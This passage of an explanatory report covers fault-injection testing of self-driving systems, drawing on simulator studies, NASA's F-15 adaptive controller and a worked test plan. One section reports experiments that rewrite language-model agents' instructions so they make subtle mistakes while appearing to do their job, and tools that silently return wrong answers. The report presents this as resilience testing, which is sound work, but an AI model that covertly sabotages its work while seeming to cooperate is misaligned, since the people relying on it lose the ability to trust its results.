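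Recorded messages are enough for testing one module by itself, but not for testing how the truck reacts. Once the planner brakes because of a fault, the truck is no longer where it was in the recording, so the later messages don't match its position. Porter and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves to get a better view of an object it can't identify, which it can't do in recorded data. The tester therefore has to inject the fault into live messages, either in a simulator that responds to the truck's movements or on a test track.

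### Damage at the interface or inside the module

Interface injection is a good way to test how the rest of the system handles a faulty module. It needs no access to the weights, so it works on a detector whose supplier keeps the software secret. It also wastes few runs, because every fault reaches the next module.

Faults inside a component often don't spread beyond it. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, by Natella, Winter and colleagues, inserted more than 10,000 programming errors into components of ten ordinary programs and traced what the components passed on. Wrong data reached the interface in 31.8% of the experiments. Excluding the experiments in which the inserted error had no effect raises the share to 55.6%, which implies that about 43% of the runs had no effect to trace.

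The same experiments show how injected data can be unrealistic. Most of the wrong values differed only slightly from the correct ones, and flipped bits were rare. The errors often affected large amounts of data at once. Natella and colleagues found that 45.8% of the errors were silent, meaning they came without an error code or other warning. If a tester replaces a distance of 30 metres with −10³⁸, the planner's simplest range check will reject it, but a distance of 33 metres will pass. Two earlier studies they cite compared injection at the interface with faults inside the component and found that the systems failed in different ways, for example with a different share of crashes.

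The programs contained no neural networks, and a damaged network may produce different kinds of errors. For example, it might miss people in dark clothing but detect everyone else, a pattern that a tester would not reproduce by deleting objects at random. Damaging the inside of the module is therefore a better way to find out how it fails and how often.

Testers can combine the two methods. They first knock out channels or corrupt weights in the detector, run it on recorded drives and save the incorrect lists it outputs. Then they inject the same kinds of errors at the interface, in many more situations than they could practically run with the damaged network. Nascimento and colleagues skipped the first step and took the cars' positions from the simulator instead of a perception network. Their tool can measure how a missed car affects the driving, but not how often a real detector would miss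 one.

### How errors travel

Many errors never affect the driving. *SoK* (2025), a review of how attacks on sensors affect autonomous vehicles, gives rules for when they do. An error counts as a planning error only if it changes something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's existence, position or type, or the vehicle's own position. A planning error has physical consequences only if it changes the commanded movement and no later control or safety override cancels it. Some outcomes require two errors at once. If the truck's detector misses a person, for instance, a collision usually also requires a lidar or monitor fault.

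A vehicle's movement can shrink an error, preserve it or make it grow. The error from one wrong steering command disappears if the next command corrects it. If the localiser is always 0.3 metres off to one side, the truck drives 0.3 metres off to the other. Late information can be much worse because it can make the error grow. Suppose the truck is 0.4 metres to the right of the centre of the road, and each second it moves sideways to cancel the offset the localiser last reported. The table gives its true position, with negative numbers to the left of the centre.

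| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on time | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports one second late | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reports two seconds late | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With half a metre to spare on each side, the truck stays on the road but never settles if the localiser's reports are one second late. If they are two seconds late, it leaves the road in the third second. Every report was accurate when the localiser made it, and every correction was the right size for the report, so testing either module alone would find nothing wrong except the delay.

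### A tracker that needs three detections in five frames

A later module can also hide errors. Suppose the developers add a tracker between the detector and the planner. It passes on an object only if the detector has found it in at least three of the last five frames. If the detector finds a person in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent of each other, the tracker succeeds with probability

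P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms cover detection in exactly five, four and three frames.

| Detection per frame | Tracker succeeds | Tracker fails |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.99% | 0.008% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The tracker tolerates scattered misses well. When the detection rate falls from 98% to 90%, its success rate barely changes, but its failure rate grows about 110-fold, while the detector's own miss rate grows fivefold. Below a 50% detection rate, the tracker does worse than the detector alone, because getting at least three detections in five attempts is then less likely than getting one in a single attempt.

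These results assume that misses are independent from frame to frame. Suppose a damaged channel makes the detector always miss the same 10% of people, perhaps because they are sitting down, and always find the rest. Detection per frame still averages 90%, but the tracker also finds only 90% of people, and waiting for more frames doesn't help. If the detector instead always misses 5% of people and finds each of the others in about 94.7% of frames, detection per frame again averages 90%. The tracker then finds 94.9% of people, and nearly all of those it misses are people the detector never finds.

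Damage is likely to cause repeated misses. Mud stays on the lens and a corrupted weight stays in memory, so the detector tends to make the same error on consecutive frames that show the same person in the same place.

Nascimento and colleagues built this distinction into their tool. The intermittent setting draws a random number in every cycle of the control program (14.5 milliseconds on average) to decide whether the fault occurs in that cycle. The permanent setting draws once, and the fault either lasts for the whole run or doesn't occur. If the truck's injector hid a person with a probability of 10% in each frame, the tracker would lose the person in 0.86% of cases, but if it drew once per run with the same probability, the tracker would lose the person in 10% of runs. A test report that only gives "10% missed detections" could describe either case, so it should also state how many frames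 in a row the detector missed each object.

### Testing modules in growing chains

The usual way to verify a modular system is to test each module separately and assume that the whole works if every module does. Porter and colleagues reject this method for autonomous systems because the decisions probably depend on effects that arise only when modules interact, modules may feed information back to earlier ones, and the same situation may not always produce the same result. The truck with late position reports shows the first two problems.

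They propose what they call cascading compositional verification. Testers first verify each module on its own. This is easier in a modular system because they know what kind of information the module receives, so they can generate artificial inputs across the whole range. They then join the modules into longer and longer chains, starting from both ends. For the truck's detector, tracker, planner and safety monitor, the chains would be:

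| Step | Starting from the detector | Starting from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector | Monitor |
| 2 | Detector and tracker | Planner and monitor |
| 3 | Detector, tracker and planner | Tracker, planner and monitor |
| 4 | All four | All four |

The separate tests of the tracker and the planner bring the total to nine. In the chains that start from the detector, each module receives the real mistakes of the modules before it. When a chain starts from the monitor, the tester controls the input exactly, so any failure must come from the modules in the chain. If the planner and monitor work well on artificial lists but the full chain fails, the likely cause is the lists that the detector and tracker produce.

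Multiplying the modules' separate pass rates is no substitute for testing the whole chain. If each of the four modules passes 99% of its tests, and one failure anywhere ruins the decision, the chain should succeed 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because the tracker removes scattered misses, or lower, because the planner was tested on clean lists and may do worse on the detector's real ones. Porter and colleagues suggest carrying the statistical uncertainty of each module's result forward to the next, which would also help testers decide how many chains they need. They wrote in 2020 that colleagues at IDA had developed a method that could support this, but they did not consider the problem fully solved.

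The method has limits that Porter and colleagues don't discuss in detail. Real systems are seldom simple chains. The truck's lidar feeds three modules, and the truck's movement changes the next camera image, creating a feedback loop that a chain with two ends leaves out. The last step therefore has to be a drive in a simulator or on a track. Porter and colleagues describe the chains as a way to check that a system works as intended, and they propose removing modules in a separate section of the chapter. Testers can combine the two ideas by injecting the same fault at the start of each chain and noting the chain length at which the decision first goes wrong.

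### Recording where an error began

If a damaged self-driving truck hits a crate, the collision alone doesn't show which module caused it. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why the usual debugging methods help little. Small failures in early modules appear only later in the pipeline. Failed tests seldom stop the program at the point of failure, as a crash would. Most modules also run in every test, so recording which code ran doesn't narrow the search.

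Testers therefore need the built-in recording that Porter and colleagues recommend, which they call cognitive instrumentation. The system must at least record its inputs and actions, but Porter and colleagues also want it to record the intermediate steps, so that testers can tell which module caused an error and which ones passed it on. People can't do this recording, partly because of the workload and partly because two road scenes that a person would describe in the same words can differ in thousands of pixels, and the system may treat them differently.

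The Department of Defense included the method in its 2025 guidebook. It says the recordings help testers distinguish between coding errors, unsuitable algorithms, too little training data and faulty sensors. It also warns that the amount of data can be overwhelming, that the recording system is expensive to build, and that the records may still not explain how AI components behave.

The amount of data depends on what the system records. If each lidar point takes 16 bytes, 100,000 points ten times a second come to about 58 gigabytes an hour. A list of 20 objects at 50 bytes each, sent at the same rate, comes to 36 megabytes an hour. A truck could keep every message between the detector and the planner for months and store the raw lidar data only for the minutes around an incident. Porter and colleagues recommend recording many values early in testing, when nobody knows which ones matter, and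 fewer later. Testers should still be able to switch channels back on after an update or accident. The records also need protection, since an adversary could read them to learn how the system decides or alter them to corrupt later training.

Given the records, testers can judge each module by the information it had. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software, checks the planner's path against the objects that the earlier modules detected, even if those differ from the real ones. It checks the control module by comparing the vehicle's movement with the planned path. Suppose the truck hits a crate:

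- If the crate was missing from the list and the path avoided everything on the list, the detector or something before it is the source.
- If the crate was on the list and the path ran through it, the planner is the source.
- If the path avoided the crate and the truck left the path, the fault lies in the steering or the brakes.

This keeps testers from attributing the detector's mistakes to the planner, but it can also hide the planner's own faults. If the detector reported the crate with a confidence of 0.4 and the planner ignored everything below 0.5, the planner's path would pass, although a more cautious planner would have slowed down.

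Replaying the drive with one correction gives stronger evidence. Porter and colleagues suggest stepping backwards through the processing stages while varying parts of the recorded data. A tester could put the crate back on the detector's list, change nothing else and rerun the simulation. If the truck stops, the missing entry was necessary for the crash. The tester then moves back one stage and replaces the muddy camera image with a clean one. If repairing the monitor would also have stopped the truck, the crash needed both faults, and fixing either would help.

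### One network from camera to steering

Some vehicles have no such interfaces. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, distinguish modular designs from end-to-end designs, in which a learned model turns sensor data directly into actions, such as the steering angle. An end-to-end truck would have no object list, so a tester could not delete a person from it.

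A tester can still degrade the driving system in three places. The tester can drop, freeze or delay the sensor data, one camera at a time, and do the same to the commands sent to the steering and brakes. The tester can also remove nodes, channels or layers inside the network, but the result is as hard to interpret as that of any other knockout test. Swapping a single label partway through, as in the F-35 example, is not realistic in such a network.

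In a simulator, the tester can partly get around this by erasing a person from the camera images but leaving them standing in the simulated road. The network then receives the same information as if it had failed to detect that person, and the simulator can still register a collision. This imitates a missed detection without needing an object list, but it doesn't imitate a network that detects the person and then mishandles the information.

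The case for modular designs depends largely on such tests. Ellis and colleagues concentrate on modular systems because people can tell what each component is responsible for, and because these systems were more common in industry and government at the time. They add that methods requiring access to a system's internals suit single components better, while methods that use only inputs and outputs are often better for whole systems. Someone testing an end-to-end vehicle can use little besides its inputs and outputs. Porter and colleagues agree that modular systems are easier to test, and note that an undivided network has fewer obvious places to attach recording equipment. They concede that undivided networks can be easier for developers to optimize.

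Supporters of end-to-end designs build on that last point. An object list contains only what its designers thought of. The entry "Person, 30 metres, 0.92" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone and about to step sideways, while a single network can learn to use such cues. On testing, supporters can also reply that a truck without an object list can't suffer from a late or stale one, and that people on the road are affected only by how the whole vehicle performs, which testers can measure in the same way for either design. Modules can be obscure too, since the truck's detector is a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

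The argument about whole-vehicle results is weakest for rare failures. If a truck fails once in 100,000 kilometres, whole-vehicle tests seldom catch the failure, and when they do, they don't show what to repair. In a modular truck, a tester can inject the missed-person fault a thousand times in an afternoon and see whether the monitor stops the truck. The same check is possible in an end-to-end truck if it has an independent monitor between the network and the brakes, so part of the dispute is about whether developers keep that one interface.

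Some designs fall between these two extremes. Developers can train all stages together as one network and still have it output a readable list of objects along the way. This list makes the vehicle easier to test only if the later stages use it, and they may instead rely on the network's internal activations. A tester can check by deleting the person from the list and seeing whether the truck still brakes. If it does, injecting faults into the list won't show how the truck responds to perception errors.

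## What happened when modules were degraded in experiments

Researchers run most experiments on damaged driving systems in simulators, where they can repeat a drive hundreds of times and crashes cause no real harm. They inject faults inside a network, between modules or at a sensor.

### Damaged nodes and weights in a driving agent

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, damaged an end-to-end driving agent called Learning by Cheating. Its network takes a camera image, the current speed and a command such as "turn left", and predicts points along the path ahead, which a conventional controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. The agent passed a run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, if it reached its destination in time without a collision.

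Without faults, the agent completed 96 of 120 runs (80%), collided in 19 and ran out of time in 5. Piazzesi and colleagues then overwrote randomly chosen nodes or weights with random values at every simulation step, and made 20 runs at each setting.

| What they overwrote | Range of the random values | Runs completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 16 |
| One node | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
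| One node in each convolutional layer | −50 to 50 | 5 of 20 | 14 |
| One node in each convolutional layer | −100 to 100 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 3 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 of 20 | 4 |

Node faults did far more harm than weight faults. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest this is because a network has so many weights that an input doesn't use all of them. The node faults were also harsher than a knockout, because they could make a node's output very large. The result doesn't show that weight faults are harmless in general, since a flipped exponent bit can turn a weight into a number far larger than 10,000.

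Each setting had 20 runs, so the figures are imprecise. A result of 16 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and 94%. The fault runs also used routes labelled v3 and v4, while the fault-free results cover only v1 and v2, so readers can't calculate retained performance from the published tables.

In the same study, four adversarial attacks on the camera image, each tested in 120 runs, had very different effects. Under one, the agent turned right at the start of every run and hit something beside the road. Under another, HopSkipJump, it still completed 62 runs, but it ignored 162 of the 339 red lights it met, compared with 28 of 417 without an attack, so counting only completed runs would have missed much of the damage.

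A fourth attack could shift the image by up to 80% of its size and rotate it by up to 160 degrees, yet the agent completed 97 runs, one more than without an attack. No agent could drive normally on images changed that much, so the attack probably left many images almost unaltered. Testers should not count runs with almost unaltered images as survived faults.

### Random and guided faults in complete driving systems

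Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a tool called DriveFI to test two industry driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They counted a hazard whenever the simulated car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

Jha and colleagues began with random faults, flipping bits in the results of calculations on the graphics chip in 2,400 runs with DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults changed a driving command without any error message, but none caused a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. The researchers expected backup systems to deal with those cases but did not test any.

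The researchers give three reasons why the systems absorbed so many faults. The software recalculates everything many times a second from new sensor data, so a brief error has little time to reach the wheels. Filters combine readings from several sensors and smooth the commands. And for most of a drive, nothing is close enough for a small mistake to matter.

Longer faults had more effect. When Jha and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen module outputs for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, Apollo's largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.7 metres, just short of a hazard. In one DriveAV run, they falsified the throttle command for 30 frames, and the car then braked to undo the extra speed. A 30-frame fault in Apollo caused a hazard because it began when the car had too little time left to stop.

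The two systems also had different weak points. Jha and colleagues counted how often a fault brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from the lane centre, than in any fault-free run. In Apollo, this happened in 46% of the runs with a steering fault, 43% with a wrong lane type, 10% with a wrong obstacle type and 7% with a throttle fault. DriveAV was not as vulnerable to lost lanes and obstacles. It has a separate network that detects free space to drive in, so it can avoid an object that the detector has lost.

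To find the rare single faults that do cause a hazard, Jha and colleagues developed a guided search:

1. Drive each scenario without faults and record the values that the modules exchange.
2. Train a statistical model on fault-free runs and runs with random faults, so that it predicts the car's speed, position and heading just after a fault.
3. For each recorded moment and each of 41 fault types, predict the safety margin, which is the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop.
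4. Keep the faults that turn a positive margin into a margin of zero or less.
5. Run only those faults in the simulator.

In one example, a car on a motorway has a margin of 20 metres until another vehicle cuts in and reduces it to 2 metres. A fault that raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a crash. The same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

Three city scenarios with Apollo gave 295,200 possible combinations of moment and fault. In under four hours, the search selected 561 of these, and 460 of the 561 (82%) caused a hazard in the simulator. The selected faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 recorded moments, mostly when a pedestrian had just come into view or the car had just begun to brake. In one scenario, where no other vehicle was in the car's lane, the search found no critical fault.

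The search never selected faults in the camera's object classification, probably because the other sensors compensated for them. It often selected faults in the throttle value (24% of the selected faults), the input of the controller that smooths the commands (18%) and the obstacle type after the sensors' data had been combined (15%). Faults are harder to compensate for when they occur after the redundant sources are combined.

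Jha and colleagues report that their method was 3,690 times faster than running every fault, which they estimated would take 615 days. That speedup leaves out the 54 hours they needed to simulate the selected faults. Including them reduces it to roughly 250 times.

At least 460 of the 295,200 faults, or about one in 640, were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have hit about eight. The 5,000 random injection experiments hit none, but they included other kinds of faults and another driving system, which could explain the difference. Nobody ran the faults that the search rejected, so the number of dangerous ones it missed is unknown.

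### False object positions at a junction

The largest set of runs comes from Nascimento and colleagues, who simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights. The car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. Their injection tool was off in 8,695 runs, and in the other 9,661 it could falsify the positions that the control program received.

The experiments compared the odds of a collision (the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none) with and without injected faults. Collisions happened in a little over 1% of the runs without faults, so an odds ratio of 5 corresponds to collisions in about 6% of runs.

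| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no fault | Average loss of distance to the nearest vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| An invented vehicle appears | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Positions arrive late | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Vehicles appear too near or too far | 1.46 times (possibly chance) | 1.52 m |

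Missing information was the most dangerous kind of error, but the results depended heavily on details of the scene. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a detectable effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds did no detectable harm, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the row reduced the odds to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the traffic, so the numbers would probably be different at another junction.

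The odds also depended on how the fault persisted. Faults that lasted the whole run multiplied them by 3.86, and flickering faults by 2.34.

The distance losses in the table are less trustworthy than the collision odds. Nascimento and colleagues set the injector's fault probability between 1% and 50%. At 50%, the car's average distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 1.77 metres. At 1%, when a permanent fault would occur in only about one run in a hundred, it still fell by 1.62 metres. Faults that rare can't explain a loss almost as large, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps a delay caused by the injector itself.

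Collision odds, in contrast, rose with the probability of a fault. They did not differ detectably from normal at 1% and 5%, but were 2.36 times normal at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times at 50%. The study covers only one junction and a deliberately simple controller.

### Losing a camera or a lidar

Designers often add a second sensor so that a vehicle can cope with losing the first, but whether it can depends on how the software combines them. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, compared several ways of combining a camera and a lidar in CARLA. Each design drove 36 routes three times with a damaged camera, a damaged lidar or both. The damage lasted the whole route and included mud on the lens, glare, motion blur, missing lidar sectors and false lidar points.

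The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision, ignored red light or other offence. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 45.

| Design | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the damaged sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, always with equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
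| TransFuser, which learns how to combine them | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Tao's design, which estimates the reliability of each part of the data | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A healthy second sensor gave no benefit when the software always weighted both sensors equally. That design scored slightly lower than a network with only the damaged sensor, although the gap was small compared with the spread of about six points between runs. Tao's design instead gives less weight to the damaged part of an image and keeps using the rest.

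With a damaged camera, TransFuser still completed 85% of its routes on average, and most of the points it lost were for offences along the way. Bad driving like this would worry the truck's operators more than a stop.

Tao and colleagues tested their design on the same kinds of damage used in its training, though on different routes and sometimes at greater severity. Their main comparison has no scores for healthy sensors, so it ranks the designs under damage but doesn't show how much performance each kept. They acknowledge that the design can no longer tell good data from bad when a sensor fails completely.

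*MambaFusion* (2026) covers complete sensor failure, but only for object detection. Its network, which was trained with missing sensors, kept 85.2% of its average precision without the camera and 67.3% without the lidar. Average precision measures how well a detector finds real objects without reporting false ones. The paper's claim that this preserves "essential safety margins" goes beyond its evidence, because it did not test the degraded detector in driving.

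The two studies' results also differ on which sensor matters more. Losing the lidar harmed MambaFusion's detection most, while camera damage harmed TransFuser's driving most. The studies used different networks, kinds of damage and tasks. A detection score doesn't include traffic lights, but Tao's car with only a lidar often ran red lights because lidar can't detect their colour.

### From recorded data to a real car

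Testers would like to use detection scores and other results on recorded data to predict how well a car will drive, because these results are easy to collect. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked how reliable such predictions are using 72 kinds of sensor corruption, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. They applied the corruptions to recorded data, then to recordings played back on the car's own computers, and finally to live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a 450-metre public street. The street had a 30 km/h speed limit, parked vehicles, curves and no lane markings.

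One study tested a network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles by grouping lidar points. Some camera corruptions that caused only small average errors on recorded data made the real car's steering unstable or led to lane departures and collisions. Others had a large effect in tests on recorded data but little visible effect on the road. The average can hide a few large errors, and on the road the car has to recover from each of them.

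Lidar corruption mainly made the modular system lose objects, but the system still placed the rest fairly accurately. Although the lidar results were more consistent than the camera results, they still predicted failures of the whole system poorly.

Detailed physical models of snow, rain and fog took too long to run in the moving car. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced them with simple formulas. In fog, for example, a lidar point at distance d is kept with probability e^(−αd), so with α = 0.02 per metre, about 37% of the points at 50 metres remain. The live tests therefore imitate weather more crudely than offline tests could, and they cover only one car and one street.

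Undamaged systems show the same gap between perception and driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined crashes of two end-to-end driving networks in staged emergencies. DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive before 95.8%. A better detector alone would therefore have prevented few of these collisions.

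The measure is fairly generous. A road user counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some detections may have come too late. The share stayed between 89% and 98% when the threshold was changed from 50% to 30% or 70%. The emergencies were designed to be difficult for the planner, so the share may be lower in ordinary traffic.

### A neural-network controller in an F-15

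In the 2000s, NASA flew the Intelligent Flight Control System with simulated damage in a modified F-15 fighter with canards, a pair of small extra wings near the nose. The system's neural network was there to compensate for damage elsewhere in the aircraft. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to work out how to move the control surfaces. The network added corrections based on the difference between the response the pilot had asked for and what the aircraft did. Its weights kept changing in flight, unlike those of the truck's detector.

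In one simulated failure, the flight computer froze a stabilator, one of the two halves of the horizontal tail. With only one half moving, the aircraft also rolls when the pilot tries to raise or lower the nose. In another simulated failure, the computer changed how the canards moved to make the aircraft less stable, as damage to the wings might.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 on tests in which pilots flew in formation with the frozen stabilator, with and without the network's corrections. The network generally improved control of pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But it also tended to cause pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and each correction adds to the swing.

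In 2009, John Burken and colleagues reported that the network had helped in earlier flights when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but had given little or no improvement when a control surface failed. They redesigned the adaptive controller to make oscillation less likely. In new flights with simulated surface failures, the redesigned controller did better than both the earlier network and the controller without adaptation.

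NASA kept the experiment safe by limiting what the research software could do. The failures were simulated in software, so the tail itself was undamaged. Pilots could switch the system off and return to the aircraft's ordinary controls, and the system disengaged automatically if it exceeded set limits. A crew whose stabilator had actually frozen could not restore normal control this way.

Pilots' judgements of a few manoeuvres can't give a failure rate, but they revealed an oscillation that a test of the network alone would have missed, because it came from the network, the damaged aircraft and the pilot together. A network that adapts to damage also behaves differently afterwards than it did in earlier tests, so testers have to examine the period of adaptation as well as the final result.

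### Faulty agents and failing tools

Some software systems consist of several language-model agents that divide a task and pass their results to one another as text. For example, one agent might plan a program, a second write it and a third check it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made agents faulty in six such systems and tested them on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, translating, and judging the quality of texts.

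The experiments introduced errors in two ways. One method rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes while seeming to do its job. The other leaves the agent unchanged, intercepts its messages and inserts errors at a chosen rate, which is interface injection applied to text instead of an object list.

Huang and colleagues compared how three structures of multi-agent system perform when some agents are faulty. In a linear structure, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, the agents discuss the task as equals. In a hierarchical one, one agent directs others, who also talk among themselves. The hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance on average, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Letting agents question each other's work, or adding an inspector to check messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents.

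The 96.4% figure is a best case, and it depends on how different the checker is from the agents it checks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20% of programs and a checker catches three quarters of the mistakes, leaving 5% of programs wrong. A second checker with the same success rate would cut this to 1.25% if its misses were independent of the first checker's. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, and the rate stays close to 5%. The truck's tracker has the same problem when a damaged detector misses the same person in every frame.

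Agents also depend on tools, such as calculators, databases and booking systems. *Tools Fail* (2024) tested models with a calculator that silently returned wrong results. The models often accepted these results, even for sums they could do correctly without the calculator.

Engineers have long caused failures in large online services on purpose to see whether the services recover, a practice called chaos engineering. In 2025, Joshua Owotogbe proposed applying it to systems of language-model agents, where the faults would be invented facts, failed agents and broken communication. His work mostly describes a framework rather than measuring results.

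*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measured 1,280 attempts at tasks such as scheduling and travel booking, using two models and two agent designs. The simulated faults included tools that responded too late, refused requests because there had been too many, sent only part of an answer or changed its format. Refused requests did the most damage. Even without tool faults, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the testers reworded the tasks or otherwise altered them without changing their meaning.

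The simpler agent design, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, performed better under combined faults than a design that also reviews its failed attempts and tries again. Retrying may have made the faults worse by sending more requests to a tool that was already rejecting them. Both models were at least a year old when the benchmark appeared, so newer ones may score differently.

### Why module results predicted so little

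Damage to a module can overstate or understate the danger. In DriveFI's bit-flip runs, roughly 46 faults reached the driving commands, and none caused a hazard. In the Passat's street tests, corruptions that looked mild on recorded data sometimes ended in lane departures. Each experiment measures a different thing, so together they don't give a single estimate of how often module damage fails to predict the outcome.

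Systems usually kept working through a fault if it was brief, if fresh data soon replaced the wrong value, or if a separate source, such as DriveAV's free-space network, could provide evidence against it. They often failed if the fault lasted, if it removed information that no other part had, or if it occurred when the margin was small. Performance could also drop sharply over a narrow range of fault severity. In the CARLA agent, doubling the range of the values injected in each layer cut the success rate from a quarter to zero, and doubling the delay at the junction turned a harmless fault into one that tripled the odds of a collision.

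DriveFI's guided search is the clearest case of successful prediction. Its model combined the fault with the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object, and four out of five of the hazards it predicted occurred. The search selected throttle errors most often, although Apollo was less sensitive to them on average than to steering errors. Ranking modules by average damage would therefore have directed testers to steering instead of throttle.

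## Writing the test plan, with a worked example

The plan for the supply truck starts with all six modules and every pair of them, because ranking modules by average damage can put them in the wrong order. The plan must also specify the number of runs, what counts as a pass, the order of the work, and which changes invalidate old results.

### The test matrix

Giving each module six conditions produced 46,656 combinations, so the plan cuts the conditions to four: intact, missing, delayed, and plausible but wrong. It leaves out frozen messages because a frozen message is a delay that keeps growing, and noise because testers can measure it separately by raising it in steps. Testers write down one concrete fault per module for each of the three faulty conditions.

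| Module | Missing | Delayed | Plausible but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No images | Images one second late | Images turned by two degrees |
| Lidar | No points | Points one second late | Points turned by two degrees |
| Localiser | No position | Position one second late | Position 0.4 metres too far left |
| Detector | No list | List one second late | List without one person |
| Planner | No commands | Commands one second late | Speed command too high by 2 metres per second |
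| Safety monitor | Nothing reaches the brakes or steering | Stop orders one second late | Every command passes unchecked |

The amounts are only starting points. To find better ones, the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends boundary search, in which software looks for the conditions under which a model's output changes quickly. If the simulated truck copes with a delay of 0.8 seconds but crashes at 1.2 seconds, the tester learns most from delays in that range.

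Six modules with four states give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations.

| Faults at the same time | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 1 |
| One | 6 modules × 3 faults = 18 |
| Two | 15 pairs of modules × 9 = 135 |
| Three or more | 3,942 |

At 300 runs each, the baseline, single faults and pairs need 154 × 300 = 46,200 runs. If each run simulates a one-hour drive at real speed, that takes 5.3 years on one computer or 19 days on 100. Testing all 4,096 combinations would take 1.4 years on 100 computers.

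Most of a drive is uneventful, so the tester can start each run a minute before the truck meets an obstacle and end it a minute after. The 46,200 runs then take the 100 computers about 15 hours. Short runs miss errors that build up over several kilometres, such as a slow drift in the localiser, so the plan should keep some full drives.

### What 300 runs without a crash establish

If the damaged truck crashes in a share p of its runs, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%, so a tester who sees no crash in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/p. The exact number is 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

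Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the fault occurs. If the camera fails on one drive in 1,000, a 1% crash rate without the camera means at most one such crash in 100,000 drives. The calculation doesn't work for cyberattacks, because the intruder decides how often they occur.

The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If all 154 combinations had a true crash rate of 1%, on average seven or eight of them would still complete 300 runs without a crash. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the tester needs about 800 runs of each, or 123,200 in total.

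The runs have to differ in route, light, traffic and when the fault starts, because 300 exact repeats of one drive give the same result 300 times. However many runs there are, they bound only the crash rate of the simulated truck, which may brake better than the real one.

Testers can save computing time by starting with 50 runs per combination, or 7,700 in all. A combination that crashes in 10% of runs has a 99.5% chance of crashing at least once in 50. Developers can fix the faults found this way before testers do the other 250 runs per combination.

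### Reaching every pair in 24 runs

A covering array is a list of runs in which every combination of states for every two modules appears at least once. Each run sets all six modules, so it covers one combination for each of the 15 pairs of modules. Two modules with four states each have 16 combinations, and a run can contain only one of them, so the array needs at least 16 runs.

The 16-run minimum is achievable with five modules but not with six. In an array of 16 runs, each pair of states for any two modules would occur exactly once, so two runs could agree on at most one module. Each module splits the 16 runs into four groups of four that share a state, which makes 24 pairs of runs that agree on it. Six modules would need 144 different pairs of runs, but 16 runs make only 120.

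A simple recipe gives 24 runs:

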